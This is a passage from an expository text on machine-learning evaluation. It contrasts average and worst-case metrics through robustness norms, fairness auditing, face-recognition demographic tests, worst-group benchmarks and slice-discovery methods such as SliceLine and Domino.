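CVaR equals the ordinary mean at α = 1 and approaches the maximum as α approaches zero. Researchers have proposed similar measures that range from the average to the worst case over small changes to an input, although most work on robustness still studies only the worst case, according to *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025).

Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use a family of norms. They raise the loss under each random perturbation δ to a power q, take the mean, and then take the qth root:

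(mean over δ of loss(x + δ)^q)^(1/q)

The q-norm of a model's loss over perturbations, (E[loss^q])^(1/q), is the mean loss at q = 1. As q grows, the highest losses count for more, and in the limit the norm is the maximum loss. If the loss is 1 for 1% of perturbations and 0 for the rest, the norm is 0.01 at q = 1, 0.63 at q = 10 and 0.95 at q = 100.

Rice and colleagues compared models trained in three ways on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The table gives the models' losses, so lower is better.

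| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| With random perturbations | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

Adversarial training ranks last at q = 1, second at q = 10 and first from q = 100 upwards. Evaluating only at the two ends of the scale would not show where the order changes.

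The measure is hard to estimate when q is high, because random sampling rarely hits the most damaging perturbations. For the standard model at q = 1,000, random sampling gave 1.216, while a more accurate method from Rice and colleagues gave 4.991. Their method starts with ordinary random perturbations, moves gradually to distributions that favour high losses, and takes the geometric mean of the losses along the way.

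Robey and colleagues object that q has no clear relationship to how robust a model is, which makes it hard to choose or interpret, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the criticism. Their alternative, probabilistic robustness, has a parameter with a plain meaning. An input counts as robust if the model errs on at most a share ρ of random perturbations, and the score is the share of inputs that are robust in this sense:

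ProbAcc(ρ) = share of inputs x for which P(h(x + δ) = y) ≥ 1 − ρ

Allowing even a tiny share of failures can greatly reduce the accuracy a model loses when it is made robust. Robey and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers that separate two bell-shaped clouds of data with d features. If the allowed share of failures, ρ, is fixed above zero and at most one half, the loss in accuracy shrinks towards zero at a rate of 1/√d as d grows. Under worst-case robustness, which allows no failures, the loss does not vanish.

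It is also a much weaker guarantee. On 88.55% of CIFAR-10 images, their own model withstood at least 99% of random perturbations, but its accuracy under a standard attack was 0.71%.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 models on probabilistic and adversarial robustness. In one set of results on CIFAR-10, a normally trained model kept its correct answers under 97.64% of small random perturbations, but the strongest attack cut its accuracy to zero. Training on random noise raised the first figure to 99.12% and left the second at zero. Adversarial training raised the two figures to 99.63% and 46.34%. The paper concludes that adversarial training generally improves probabilistic robustness "for free", but not the other way round.

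This conclusion depends on which images the percentages cover. Those for random perturbations cover only images that the model classified correctly before perturbation, and adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 94.85% to 83.83%, a loss that Zhang and colleagues also report. Multiplying each model's accuracy on unaltered images by the share of correct classifications that survive random perturbation gives the share of all cases in which the model is right both before and after. That share is about 92.6% for the normally trained model and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one. Someone who expects random noise and no attackers would probably do better with the normally trained model.

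### Searching a rich family of groups

A model can look fair on every attribute separately and still treat some combinations of attributes very differently. Kearns and colleagues imagine a population split evenly by race and gender, and a model that approves only black men and white women. It approves 50% of men, of women, of black people and of white people, but no black women. They call this **fairness gerrymandering**. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common fairness methods often met their targets for each attribute but not for combinations.

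The main obstacle to checking every combination of attributes is computing time, since 30 yes-or-no attributes already define more than a billion groups. Data are a smaller obstacle, because the sample needed to estimate all the rates grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

Kearns and colleagues measure unfairness to a group as its prevalence times the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate, so very small groups count for little. An auditor has to find a group for which this product exceeds some threshold, or establish that there is none. Kearns and colleagues prove that this task is essentially equivalent to a known problem called weak agnostic learning. In that problem, an algorithm receives labelled examples and a family of rules, at least one of which predicts the labels somewhat better than a coin flip. The algorithm has to find a rule that also beats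 a coin flip, though possibly by a smaller margin. The problem is "agnostic" because no rule has to fit the labels perfectly, and "weak" because a small advantage is enough.

To see the connection, treat the model's decisions as the labels and membership of each group as a rule. Suppose that the model approves half of all people, and that a group with prevalence a has an approval rate of 1/2 + β. Guessing "approved" for members of the group and "rejected" for everyone else is then right with probability

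1/2 + 2aβ

In the example, black women make up a quarter of the population, and the model approves none of them. Guessing "rejected" for them and "approved" for everyone else is right 75% of the time. Finding a group that the model treats unusually is therefore equivalent to finding a rule that predicts its decisions better than a coin flip.

Weak agnostic learning is hard even for simple families, such as groups defined by combinations of yes-or-no attributes or by whether a weighted sum of attributes exceeds a threshold. Under standard assumptions about computation, for some populations no algorithm can complete the audit in polynomial time, which is time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

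This is a worst-case result, and it could be as misleading about practice as the worst-case analysis of the simplex method. Logistic regression and other common methods often learn good rules from real data even though the general problem is hard. The equivalence also holds for each population separately, so a method that solves the learning problem on an auditor's data can also solve the auditing problem there. An auditor can train an ordinary classifier to predict the model's decisions from people's attributes, then examine the groups it picks out. Kearns and colleagues did this with simple regression on a dataset about communities and crime, with groups defined by thresholds on weighted sums of 18 attributes.

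A positive result from such a search is much stronger evidence than a negative one, because once the search has found a group, the auditor can check its approval rate by counting, preferably on new data. If the search finds nothing, there may be no such group, or the method may have missed it. An auditor with a negative result should therefore report the family of groups searched and the method used, and should not claim that the model is fair to every group in the family.

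### An average that hid good performance

So far the danger has been that a good average hides a bad part, but a bad average can also hide a good part. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study verifiers, which are models that score the outputs of another model. In their setting an output succeeds only if it meets two conditions, F and M, and the verifier's job is to check F. The developer audits the verifier by its AUC against overall success. This is the probability that the verifier scores a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is a weighted average:

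AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

Here q is the share of failures that meet F and fail only M. A_own measures how well the verifier does its intended job, separating successes from outputs that fail F. A_cross measures how well it separates successes from outputs that fail only M. A verifier that checked F perfectly and nothing else would have an A_cross of 0.5.

As the model producing the outputs learns to meet F, fewer outputs fail F and q rises. The AUC of a perfect verifier then falls towards 0.5. Outputs that fail F are in effect a group with prevalence 1 − q, so by the same m/a limit, A_own can be as high as AUC/(1 − q), up to a maximum of 1. Cieślak and Łubiński prove that once q is at least as large as both AUC and 1 − AUC, the AUC is compatible with any value of A_own from 0 to 1.

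Their experiments reached this point. On an engine-design task, q was at least 0.916 after training and the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.58, which looks like guessing, but A_own, measured directly, was between 0.94 and 0.99. On a set of mathematics problems, the AUC of a verifier that checked answer format fell from 0.92 to 0.51 while its A_own stayed above 0.99.

A developer who trusted the AUC might replace a good verifier with a worse one. On the engine-design task, an imperfect verifier had a higher AUC than a perfect one, 0.532 against 0.515, because it had picked up some information about M. Retraining can also make a verifier worse. In an experiment on software that processes heart signals, where F meant staying within time and memory limits, Cieślak and Łubiński retrained verifiers on recent outputs labelled by overall success. The verifiers' AUC for detecting failures of F fell by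 about 0.1 for small neural networks and by more than 0.4 for models built from decision trees, and more violations then got through. They prevented this loss by labelling the outputs by F and adding back older outputs that included failures of F.

None of the verifiers retrained in the experiments was as big as a large language model. The problem disappears if the developer has reliable labels for F and enough failures of F to test the verifier on them directly.

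### Maximin against expected loss

The dispute over how much the worst case should count in a decision is older than machine learning. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. The rule, now called maximin, selects the option whose worst possible outcome is best. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls used similar reasoning to argue that people who did not know what position they would have in society would choose the arrangement that was best for the worst-off. In model evaluation, Wald's rule corresponds to the worst case over shifted distributions, and Rawls's argument corresponds to the worst case over groups, as in minimax fairness.

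Li and colleagues present their worst-subpopulation score as an application of Rawls's theory, with loss as the thing society distributes. The theory fits only loosely, because Rawls's worst-off are the people with the poorest prospects in life, who may not be the people a particular model serves worst. Rawls also said that maximin was not meant for small-scale choices, such as how a doctor should treat patients.

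The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that maximin leads to absurd choices because it takes no account of how unlikely the worst outcome is. In one example, a person must choose between a tedious job in New York and a much better one in Chicago. Under maximin, the person must refuse the better job because the plane to Chicago might crash. Harsanyi thought that rational people maximise expected utility instead. In his view, people who do not know which position in society they will have should treat every position as equally likely, and so maximise average utility.

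The two rules can disagree about the fracture model and its rival, which is right on 93% of X-rays of every kind. If all errors are equally harmful, the fracture model is better when portable X-rays make up less than about 6.8% of the total. Suppose the hospitals know only that next year's share will be between zero and 10%. At 10%, the worst case for the fracture model, its error rate would be 8.8% and its rival's 7%, so maximin favours the rival. Someone who follows Harsanyi and treats every share in the range as equally likely expects an error rate of 6% from the fracture model and 7% from its rival, and so chooses the fracture model.

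The main question is whether not knowing the share justifies treating its possible values as equally likely. If the hospitals have ten years of records in which the share has drifted up and down within this range, Harsanyi's method is better justified. If they are about to replace their machines and don't know what they will buy, the equal probabilities are made up, and a different made-up distribution could reverse the choice. Maximin is better justified against attackers, because they choose the inputs themselves.

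Even where Harsanyi is right, he needs an average weighted by harm, as in the earlier comparison of the two fracture models, rather than overall accuracy. Such an average is enough to decide only if people know the probabilities and how much harm each error does, and accept that a benefit to one group can make up for a harm to another. If the harms or the prevalences are unknown, the evaluator can calculate the expected harm over a stated range of plausible values and report the highest result, which is again a worst case, taken over that range.

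Rawls was concerned with fairness as well as uncertainty. Someone who thinks it wrong for the same patients to bear most of the errors year after year has a reason to want the worst-group figure, even if they know how likely and how harmful each error is.

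## Test results split by group

A model can have a high average score and still do badly on a small group. Testers can estimate how well it does on each group by recording which group each case belongs to and scoring the groups separately. Some of the best-known results of this kind concern software that analyses faces.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They built a new test set from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, because existing sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces. They labelled each face by sex and by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology for skin type, and combined the labels into four groups. The table gives the error rates for two of the groups and the result of a later retest.

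| Program | All faces | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned women, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Darker-skinned women accounted for about a fifth of the photographs but about 70% of Microsoft's errors. Splitting Microsoft's results by sex alone would have given an error rate of about 11% for women, roughly half the rate for darker-skinned women.

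Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the retest in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, and published it the next year in *Actionable Auditing*. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% on darker-skinned women. The comparison suggests that publishing the group figures prompted the improvements, although companies were not randomly assigned to the first test, and the three could have tuned their programs to this kind of photograph.

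### Official tests of face recognition

Police and border agencies mostly want software that recognises who someone is, which is a different task from guessing their sex. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) compared the performance of recognition algorithms by sex, age, and race or country of birth, and the agency has kept testing new ones. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (September 2026) reported that the best-performing algorithms had changed but the differences between groups had persisted.

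The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software that searches the UK's Police National Database. The test used 401 volunteers and a reference database of about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by sex and across three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, and the software ranked it first in all but three. In a further 3,914 searches the database contained no photograph of the volunteer, so any match was wrong.

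The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and the police can set a threshold below which it reports nothing. A threshold of 0.8 produced a wrong match in 2.7% of the searches that should have found nobody. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated wrong matches, but the software then missed about 8% of the people who were in the database.

| Group | Wrong match, threshold 0.8 | Missed, threshold 0.9 |
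|---|---|---|
| All volunteers | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| White women | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 17.0% |

The worst-off group depends on the type of error. Black women had the most wrong matches, roughly half of the total, although they were only 15% of the volunteers. Black men had few wrong matches but the most misses, though the difference in misses between them and Black women was just short of statistically significant. A wrong match can make a suspect of someone whose photograph happens to be in the database, while a miss means the police fail to identify the person they are looking for.

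These figures come from small groups. There were 60 Black women, and the 95% interval around their 9.9% runs from roughly 5% to 15%. The rate for all white volunteers was 0.04%, which probably reflects a single wrong match and is too uncertain to support a claim that Black women's rate was 250 times as high. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* divides people into 50 groups by region of birth, age and sex. It reports the ratio of the worst group's false match rate to the best group's, which can have the same problem, and the ratio of the worst group's rate to the mean, which depends less on a single very low figure.

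Who the police search for also affects who is wrongly matched, because most wrong matches have the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the photograph. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong matches and white men 4%. When the National Physical Laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%, although the software was the same.

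If a model makes no errors on a test, its error rates cannot differ between groups. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes tests of an algorithm intended for a new Home Office service. Over a wide range of thresholds, the algorithm identified everyone correctly and made no wrong matches, so every group had an error rate of zero. At a much stricter threshold, it identified 95% of people overall, 97.4% of Asian volunteers and 90.2% of Black women. The test photographs were mostly of good quality, however, and blurred or badly lit photographs from real investigations could lower the similarity scores and make some of these differences matter in practice.

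### How benchmarks came to report the worst group

A 2019 paper by Sagawa, Koh and colleagues on **group distributionally robust optimisation**, or group DRO, helped make worst-group accuracy a standard score in neural network research. One of their tests, Waterbirds, has pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In the training data, 95% of the birds have the matching background. A model that used only the background would therefore be right on 95% of those pictures but wrong on every bird with a mismatched background. A normally trained network was about 97% accurate on average but only 60% accurate in its worst group.

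Group DRO, like minimax fairness, aims to do as well as possible on the worst group. Large networks make this harder because they can fit every training example, which leaves the training loss close to zero for all groups and no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that they also had to stop the network from memorising the training data, either by penalising large weights or by ending training early. With those limits, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks while average accuracy stayed high. The method needs a group label for every training example, which many datasets lack.

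WILDS, a collection of datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, extended this kind of scoring to more realistic problems. Its satellite-image task scores a model by its accuracy on the region where it does worst. Another task, detecting toxic comments, groups comments by the identities they mention and by whether they are toxic. Normal training on that task gave an average accuracy of about 92% and a worst-group accuracy of 56%.

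In *Change Is Hard* (2023), Yang and colleagues introduced SubpopBench and used it to compare 20 training methods on 12 datasets. The methods helped with some differences between groups, such as misleading backgrounds, but not with others, such as groups absent from the training data. Yang and colleagues also found that raising worst-group accuracy could lower other measures, including the share of correct predictions for the class a model predicts least reliably. A developer who reports only worst-group accuracy may therefore miss these declines.

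When nobody has recorded the groups, an evaluator can still split results by class, since every labelled test set contains the correct answers. *Classifiers Should Do Well Even on Their Worst Classes* recommends reporting these figures alongside accuracy and points out that they require no new data. Yang and colleagues found that choosing models by their performance on the worst class was a surprisingly good substitute for using the worst group.

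### When the two scores rise together

Average and worst-group accuracy rise together when a change improves something every group needs, such as the ability to recognize bird shapes in Waterbirds. They diverge when a model does better on common cases by relying on a feature that causes errors on rare ones, such as the background in Waterbirds images. They can also diverge when an improvement helps only the larger groups.

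*Where Detectors Fail* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested fake-news detectors that judge social media posts from their text and pictures, and split the results by subject. On the Chinese dataset Weibo21, an existing system, DAMMFND, averaged 91.58% and the paper's own system, EGMD, averaged 91.63%. DAMMFND scored lowest on military news, at 86.96%, while EGMD scored lowest on disasters, at 89.66%. A third system averaged 88.65% but ranged from 97.37% on military news to 75.00% on science.

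A system can also have the higher average but score lower on its weakest subject. On another dataset, Weibo, a system called FSRU averaged 92.65% but scored 74.44% on its weakest subject, while MiMOE-FND averaged 90.45% and scored 87.72% on its weakest.

EGMD had the higher minimum on Weibo21, but DAMMFND was more accurate on three of the nine subjects, including politics and entertainment. The 2.7-point difference between their minimums is also uncertain, because Weibo21 contains only 339 military posts. If between a tenth and a fifth of them were in the test set, a single post would change the accuracy on that subject by 1.5 to 3 points. Feng and colleagues averaged five training runs, which reduces the noise from training but not the noise from having so few test posts.

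They also examined whether models do badly on small subjects because those subjects have few posts. The largest subject in Weibo21 has 11 times as many posts as the smallest, so they built a new version in which it has only 1.27 times as many. In the new version, the differences between the subjects' error rates and the overall rates shrank by 38% for EGMD and hardly at all for DAMMFND, so adding data for small subjects doesn't automatically help a model on them. However, the share of military posts that were fake also fell from about 65% to about 24%, which could itself have made that subject easier or harder.

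### Accuracy on the line

If models that do better on average usually do better elsewhere too, developers can choose a model by its average without testing every group or setting. The strongest evidence that they do is in *Accuracy on the Line*, by Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), who trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on fresh examples from the population it was trained on (familiar data) and on examples from a different population (new data), such as photographs from other wildlife cameras or satellite images from later years.

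Older theory limits how far a model's accuracy on familiar and new data can differ, but the limits are so loose that two equally accurate models could do very differently on new data. Miller and colleagues instead found that the models often lay close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so an improvement from 98% to 99% is a larger step than one from 50% to 51%. R² measures the line's fit as the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

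| Familiar data → new data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected copy | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-V2, a newly collected copy | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images → later years, scored by worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs → other cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs → other cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

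Most models did worse on the new data, but they kept nearly the same order. Training for longer, using more data from the same source or changing a model's settings moved the model along the line relating original scores to new ones, rather than off it. The satellite result is especially useful for defending averages, because the line held even when the score used was the worst group's. According to *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), several earlier benchmark papers had also observed similar relationships.

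One exception was Camelyon17, in which models look for tumours in tissue slides and the new data come from a hospital not in the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one.

A high correlation can also overstate how much the average helps a developer choose a model. Very poor models will probably do badly on both familiar and new data, so including some of them can by itself produce a strong correlation. A developer usually chooses among the best few models, whose scores on familiar data differ little and whose order on new data may be much less predictable.

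### Subsets on which better models do worse

The line describes accuracy on the new data as a whole. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for parts of the new data on which the relationship reverses, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. Their method, OODSelect, starts with between 710 and 4,200 trained models per dataset and a record of which new examples each model got right. It then looks for a subset of a chosen size S by minimising

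corr(A, B(s)) + λ × (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

Here A lists the models' accuracies on familiar data, and B(s) lists their accuracies on the selected new examples, both after the Φ⁻¹ transformation. The number sⱼ indicates whether example j is in the subset. Trying every subset would take far too long, so the method lets each sⱼ take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusts them gradually. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the subset close to the required size.

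A search over this many examples could easily find a correlation that arises by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models to select examples, 20% to tune the method and the remaining 20% to measure the final correlation.

The most striking result was for chest X-rays. The models were trained on four collections to detect whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 across all 71,433 new X-rays, but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000, more than three-quarters of them. The paper's appendix gives a weaker correlation of −0.46 for a subset of the same size. The table uses the appendix's figures. For each dataset, it shows the largest subset that the paper counts as reversed, which means a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

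| New data | Correlation, all examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
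| Wildlife photographs | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Better models can do worse on 77% of the X-rays and still do better overall. Suppose a strong model is 30 points more accurate than a weak one on 23% of the images and 5 points less accurate on the other 77%. Its overall accuracy is then about 3 points higher. The 5-point loss is also an average, so the strong model may do better on many images within the 77%. The reversal therefore holds for the subset of 55,000 X-rays as a whole, but not necessarily for each X-ray in it.

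A correlation of −0.3 or −0.6 describes a tendency across hundreds of models, so the best model overall could still do fairly well on the subset. The correlation doesn't establish that this model is the worst there, although Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) that the best average model "could be the worst model" for 6% to 75% of the new data.

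### Could the search find such a subset anywhere?

The correlation was also negative among test models that the search had never used. This partly answers the objection that an optimiser with tens of thousands of examples to choose from will always find some on which good models happen to fail. If those failures were only luck, the correlation would be negative among the models used in the search but positive among other models, which would fail on different examples. When Salaudeen and colleagues put entire families of network designs in either the selection set or the test set, the effect became weaker but did not disappear.

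PACS is further evidence against the objection. Its models learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the new data are sketches. The same optimiser found a subset with a correlation of −0.30, but it had only 250 sketches, and at 750 the correlation was already about zero. Even the small subset is doubtful because its rank correlation, which uses only the models' order and so is less sensitive to a few extreme models, was positive. The rank correlation was also positive for the 60,000 slides from hospital 5. According to the paper, using rank correlations leaves its conclusions unchanged, but that fits the chest X-rays much better than these two cases. In their conference abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues say the usual positive correlation "can be" an artifact of combining different examples, which is easier to defend than the preprint's "is often".

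Two comparisons test whether the subset's size or difficulty explains the reversal. Randomly chosen subsets of 55,000 X-rays had a correlation of 0.84, so size alone does not explain it. Subsets of the examples that models most often got wrong mostly had correlations near zero, which suggests that OODSelect was not simply collecting hard cases. The comparison with hard examples is less informative for small subsets, where the correlation is often exactly zero, presumably because every model got every example wrong, leaving no differences to correlate. Difficulty may still partly explain the reversal for the X-rays, since the 7,500 most often misclassified had a correlation of −0.44.

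Wrong labels could also produce a reversal. If an X-ray of a healthy chest is labelled "abnormal", a better model is more likely to call it healthy and be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues tested models that match pictures with text, which they had not trained on these tasks. These models' accuracies on the familiar data and on the selected subsets rose together, with a correlation of 0.94 for chest X-rays. This is some evidence against wrong labels as the explanation, because if most of the selected labels were wrong, the better of these models should also have done worse on the subsets.

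The cause of the reversals remains uncertain. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute them to spurious correlations, clues that work on the familiar data but mislead models elsewhere, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the correlation negative. The selected X-rays differ from the rest in patients' sex and race and in how often certain conditions appear, but the reported differences are modest. For example, about 68% of the selected X-rays had one category of pleural finding, compared with 61% of the full set.

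The study held out models but not images, so it shows that better models from this population tend to do worse on these particular X-rays. It does not show that they would do worse on new X-rays of the same kind. To test that, researchers would have to describe the subset in terms that apply to new images, collect more images that fit the description, and see whether better models do worse on those too.

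## Experiments on finding failing slices in test data

When test cases have no group labels, testers can search the results for groups of cases that fail together, which researchers call slice discovery. Some methods, such as OODSelect, produce only a list of failing cases. A developer who wants to collect more training data of the failing kind, or to stop using the model on such cases, also needs a description that applies to new inputs.

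### Hidden stratification

The best-known early example comes from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that a label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different. If the test data record only the label, a model can miss one kind of tumour without anyone noticing, a problem the paper called **hidden stratification**.

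The main case was a model that detects collapsed lungs, trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. Labelling the test set for drains confirmed the pattern. The model's AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors were already treating. The model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

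Reading through errors works only if the reader spots the pattern. A more systematic approach is to list the important subtypes in advance and label the test examples by subtype. Oakden-Rayner's team did this for a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures and found that it detected only 90.0% of subtle ones. There were just 38 subtle fractures, so the model missed about four. This approach takes a lot of specialists' time and cannot reveal a subtype that nobody thought to list.

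The researchers also tried an automatic method that grouped the X-rays of collapsed lungs by the model's internal representation and compared error rates between groups. Only 17% of the X-rays in the high-error group had drains, against 84% in the low-error group. A person comparing the two groups would probably have noticed the drains. On a collection of bone X-rays, the same method barely separated the subtypes the researchers already knew about.

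### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

If the test data include attributes such as age, sex and type of machine, a program can search their combinations for failing slices, but it cannot try them all. With 20 attributes that each take five values, and the option of leaving any attribute out, there are 6²⁰ combinations, or more than three quadrillion.

Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe, starts with slices defined by one attribute and measures how much worse the model does on each than on all other cases:

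effect size = √2 × (mean loss inside − mean loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

The effect size for the fracture model's errors on portable X-rays is about 1.5, and by a common rule of thumb anything above 1.3 is very large. Slice Finder takes the slices whose effect size exceeds a threshold, tests whether the difference is statistically significant, correcting for the number of tests, and reports the slices that pass. It then adds a second attribute to the slices it did not report, tests the combinations, and continues with three or more attributes until it has found as many slices as the user asked for.

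Slice Finder saves time by never subdividing a slice that it has already reported. This also keeps the descriptions short, but it can hide the worst failures. If the fracture model got 60% of portable X-rays wrong and 90% of portable X-rays of children, Slice Finder would report the portable X-rays and stop there. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, raise this objection, and they also want a guarantee that the search has found the worst slices. Their program ranks slices by a score that rewards a high error rate and penalises a small size:

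score = α × (error rate in slice / average error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (n/size of slice − 1)

Here n is the number of test cases, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the error rate. The portable X-rays have ten times the average error rate and make up a twentieth of the test cases. Their score is 7.6 if α is 0.95, but −5 if α is 0.5.

No slice can have a positive score at α = 0.5. By the m/a limit, a slice with a twentieth of the cases, for example, can have at most 20 times the average error rate, so the first bracket can never be larger than the second. The paper's listing of the algorithm gives 0.5 as the default, but the search returns only slices that score above zero, so users need to set α higher.

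SliceLine prunes the search by calculating the highest score a combination could have. Every combination is the overlap of simpler slices, so it cannot contain more cases or errors than any of them. Suppose 150 of the 10,000 X-rays show children under five, and the fracture model gets 12 of these wrong. The slice "portable X-rays of children under five" then has at most 150 cases and 12 errors. With α at 0.95 and the default minimum size (100 cases here), its score cannot be higher than about −3, so SliceLine can discard it, and every narrower slice within it, without looking at the data. SliceLine also discards any combination whose highest possible score is below that of the lowest-scoring slice on its current list.

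This finds the true top-scoring slices, whereas Slice Finder may stop before reaching them. But pruning does not always remove enough combinations to make the search fast, and the guarantee covers only slices that the recorded attributes can describe. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to doctors do not always match the attributes developers have. Neither program could have found the missing chest drains unless someone had recorded them.

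### Grouping cases by what they look like

Other methods work directly on raw inputs such as images. They turn each input into an **embedding**, a list of numbers chosen so that similar inputs get similar lists, then look for clusters of embeddings where the model makes many errors.

Domino, from Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, takes its embeddings from a separate model such as CLIP, which places pictures and phrases in the same space, so that a picture of a dog lands near the words "a dog". Domino then assumes that every case belongs to one of k slices, and that within a slice the embeddings form a bell-shaped cloud and the correct labels and the model's predictions each occur with fixed frequencies. It searches for the slices that make the observed data most probable by maximising

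Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ

where zᵢ is the embedding of case i, yᵢ its correct label, ŷᵢ the model's prediction and Sⱼ the jth slice. A high γ favours slices whose members share the same type of error, and a low γ favours slices whose members look alike.

To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its members and subtracts the average embedding of their class. This leaves roughly what distinguishes the slice from the rest of the class. For a slice of bicycles photographed at night, it should remove "bicycle" and leave something close to "night". Domino then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one closest to the difference.

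The choice of embedding limits what a search can find. The audited model's own representation is a natural choice, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that it may contain little trace of some differences that cause errors. Training encourages a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to its task, such as differences in how a machine produced the image.

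### Planting a failure and looking for it

Researchers usually do not know all of a real model's failures, so they cannot tell what a search has missed. To measure this, they plant a failure on purpose. Eyuboglu's team built 1,235 such tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, using three causes of failure. Some slices were rare in the training data, at 1% to 10% of their class, some involved a misleading clue, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds, and some had up to 30% of their labels wrong. The team used a trained model only if its accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the planted slice.

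The usual measure of success is **precision at 10**, which is the share of the ten cases placed most confidently in a slice that belong to the planted slice. If the method returns several slices, only the best match counts. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the slice's exact name in 35% of the tests. Using the trained classifier's own representation instead of CLIP lowered precision at 10 on photographs by nearly 15 points. The loss was much smaller for misleading clues, presumably because a model that relies on a clue has to represent it.

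A trained model may also have failures that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding them. The researchers therefore also simulated models whose errors outside the planted slice were random. For misleading clues in photographs, a simple baseline that grouped cases by correct label and model prediction did better than Domino's clustering.

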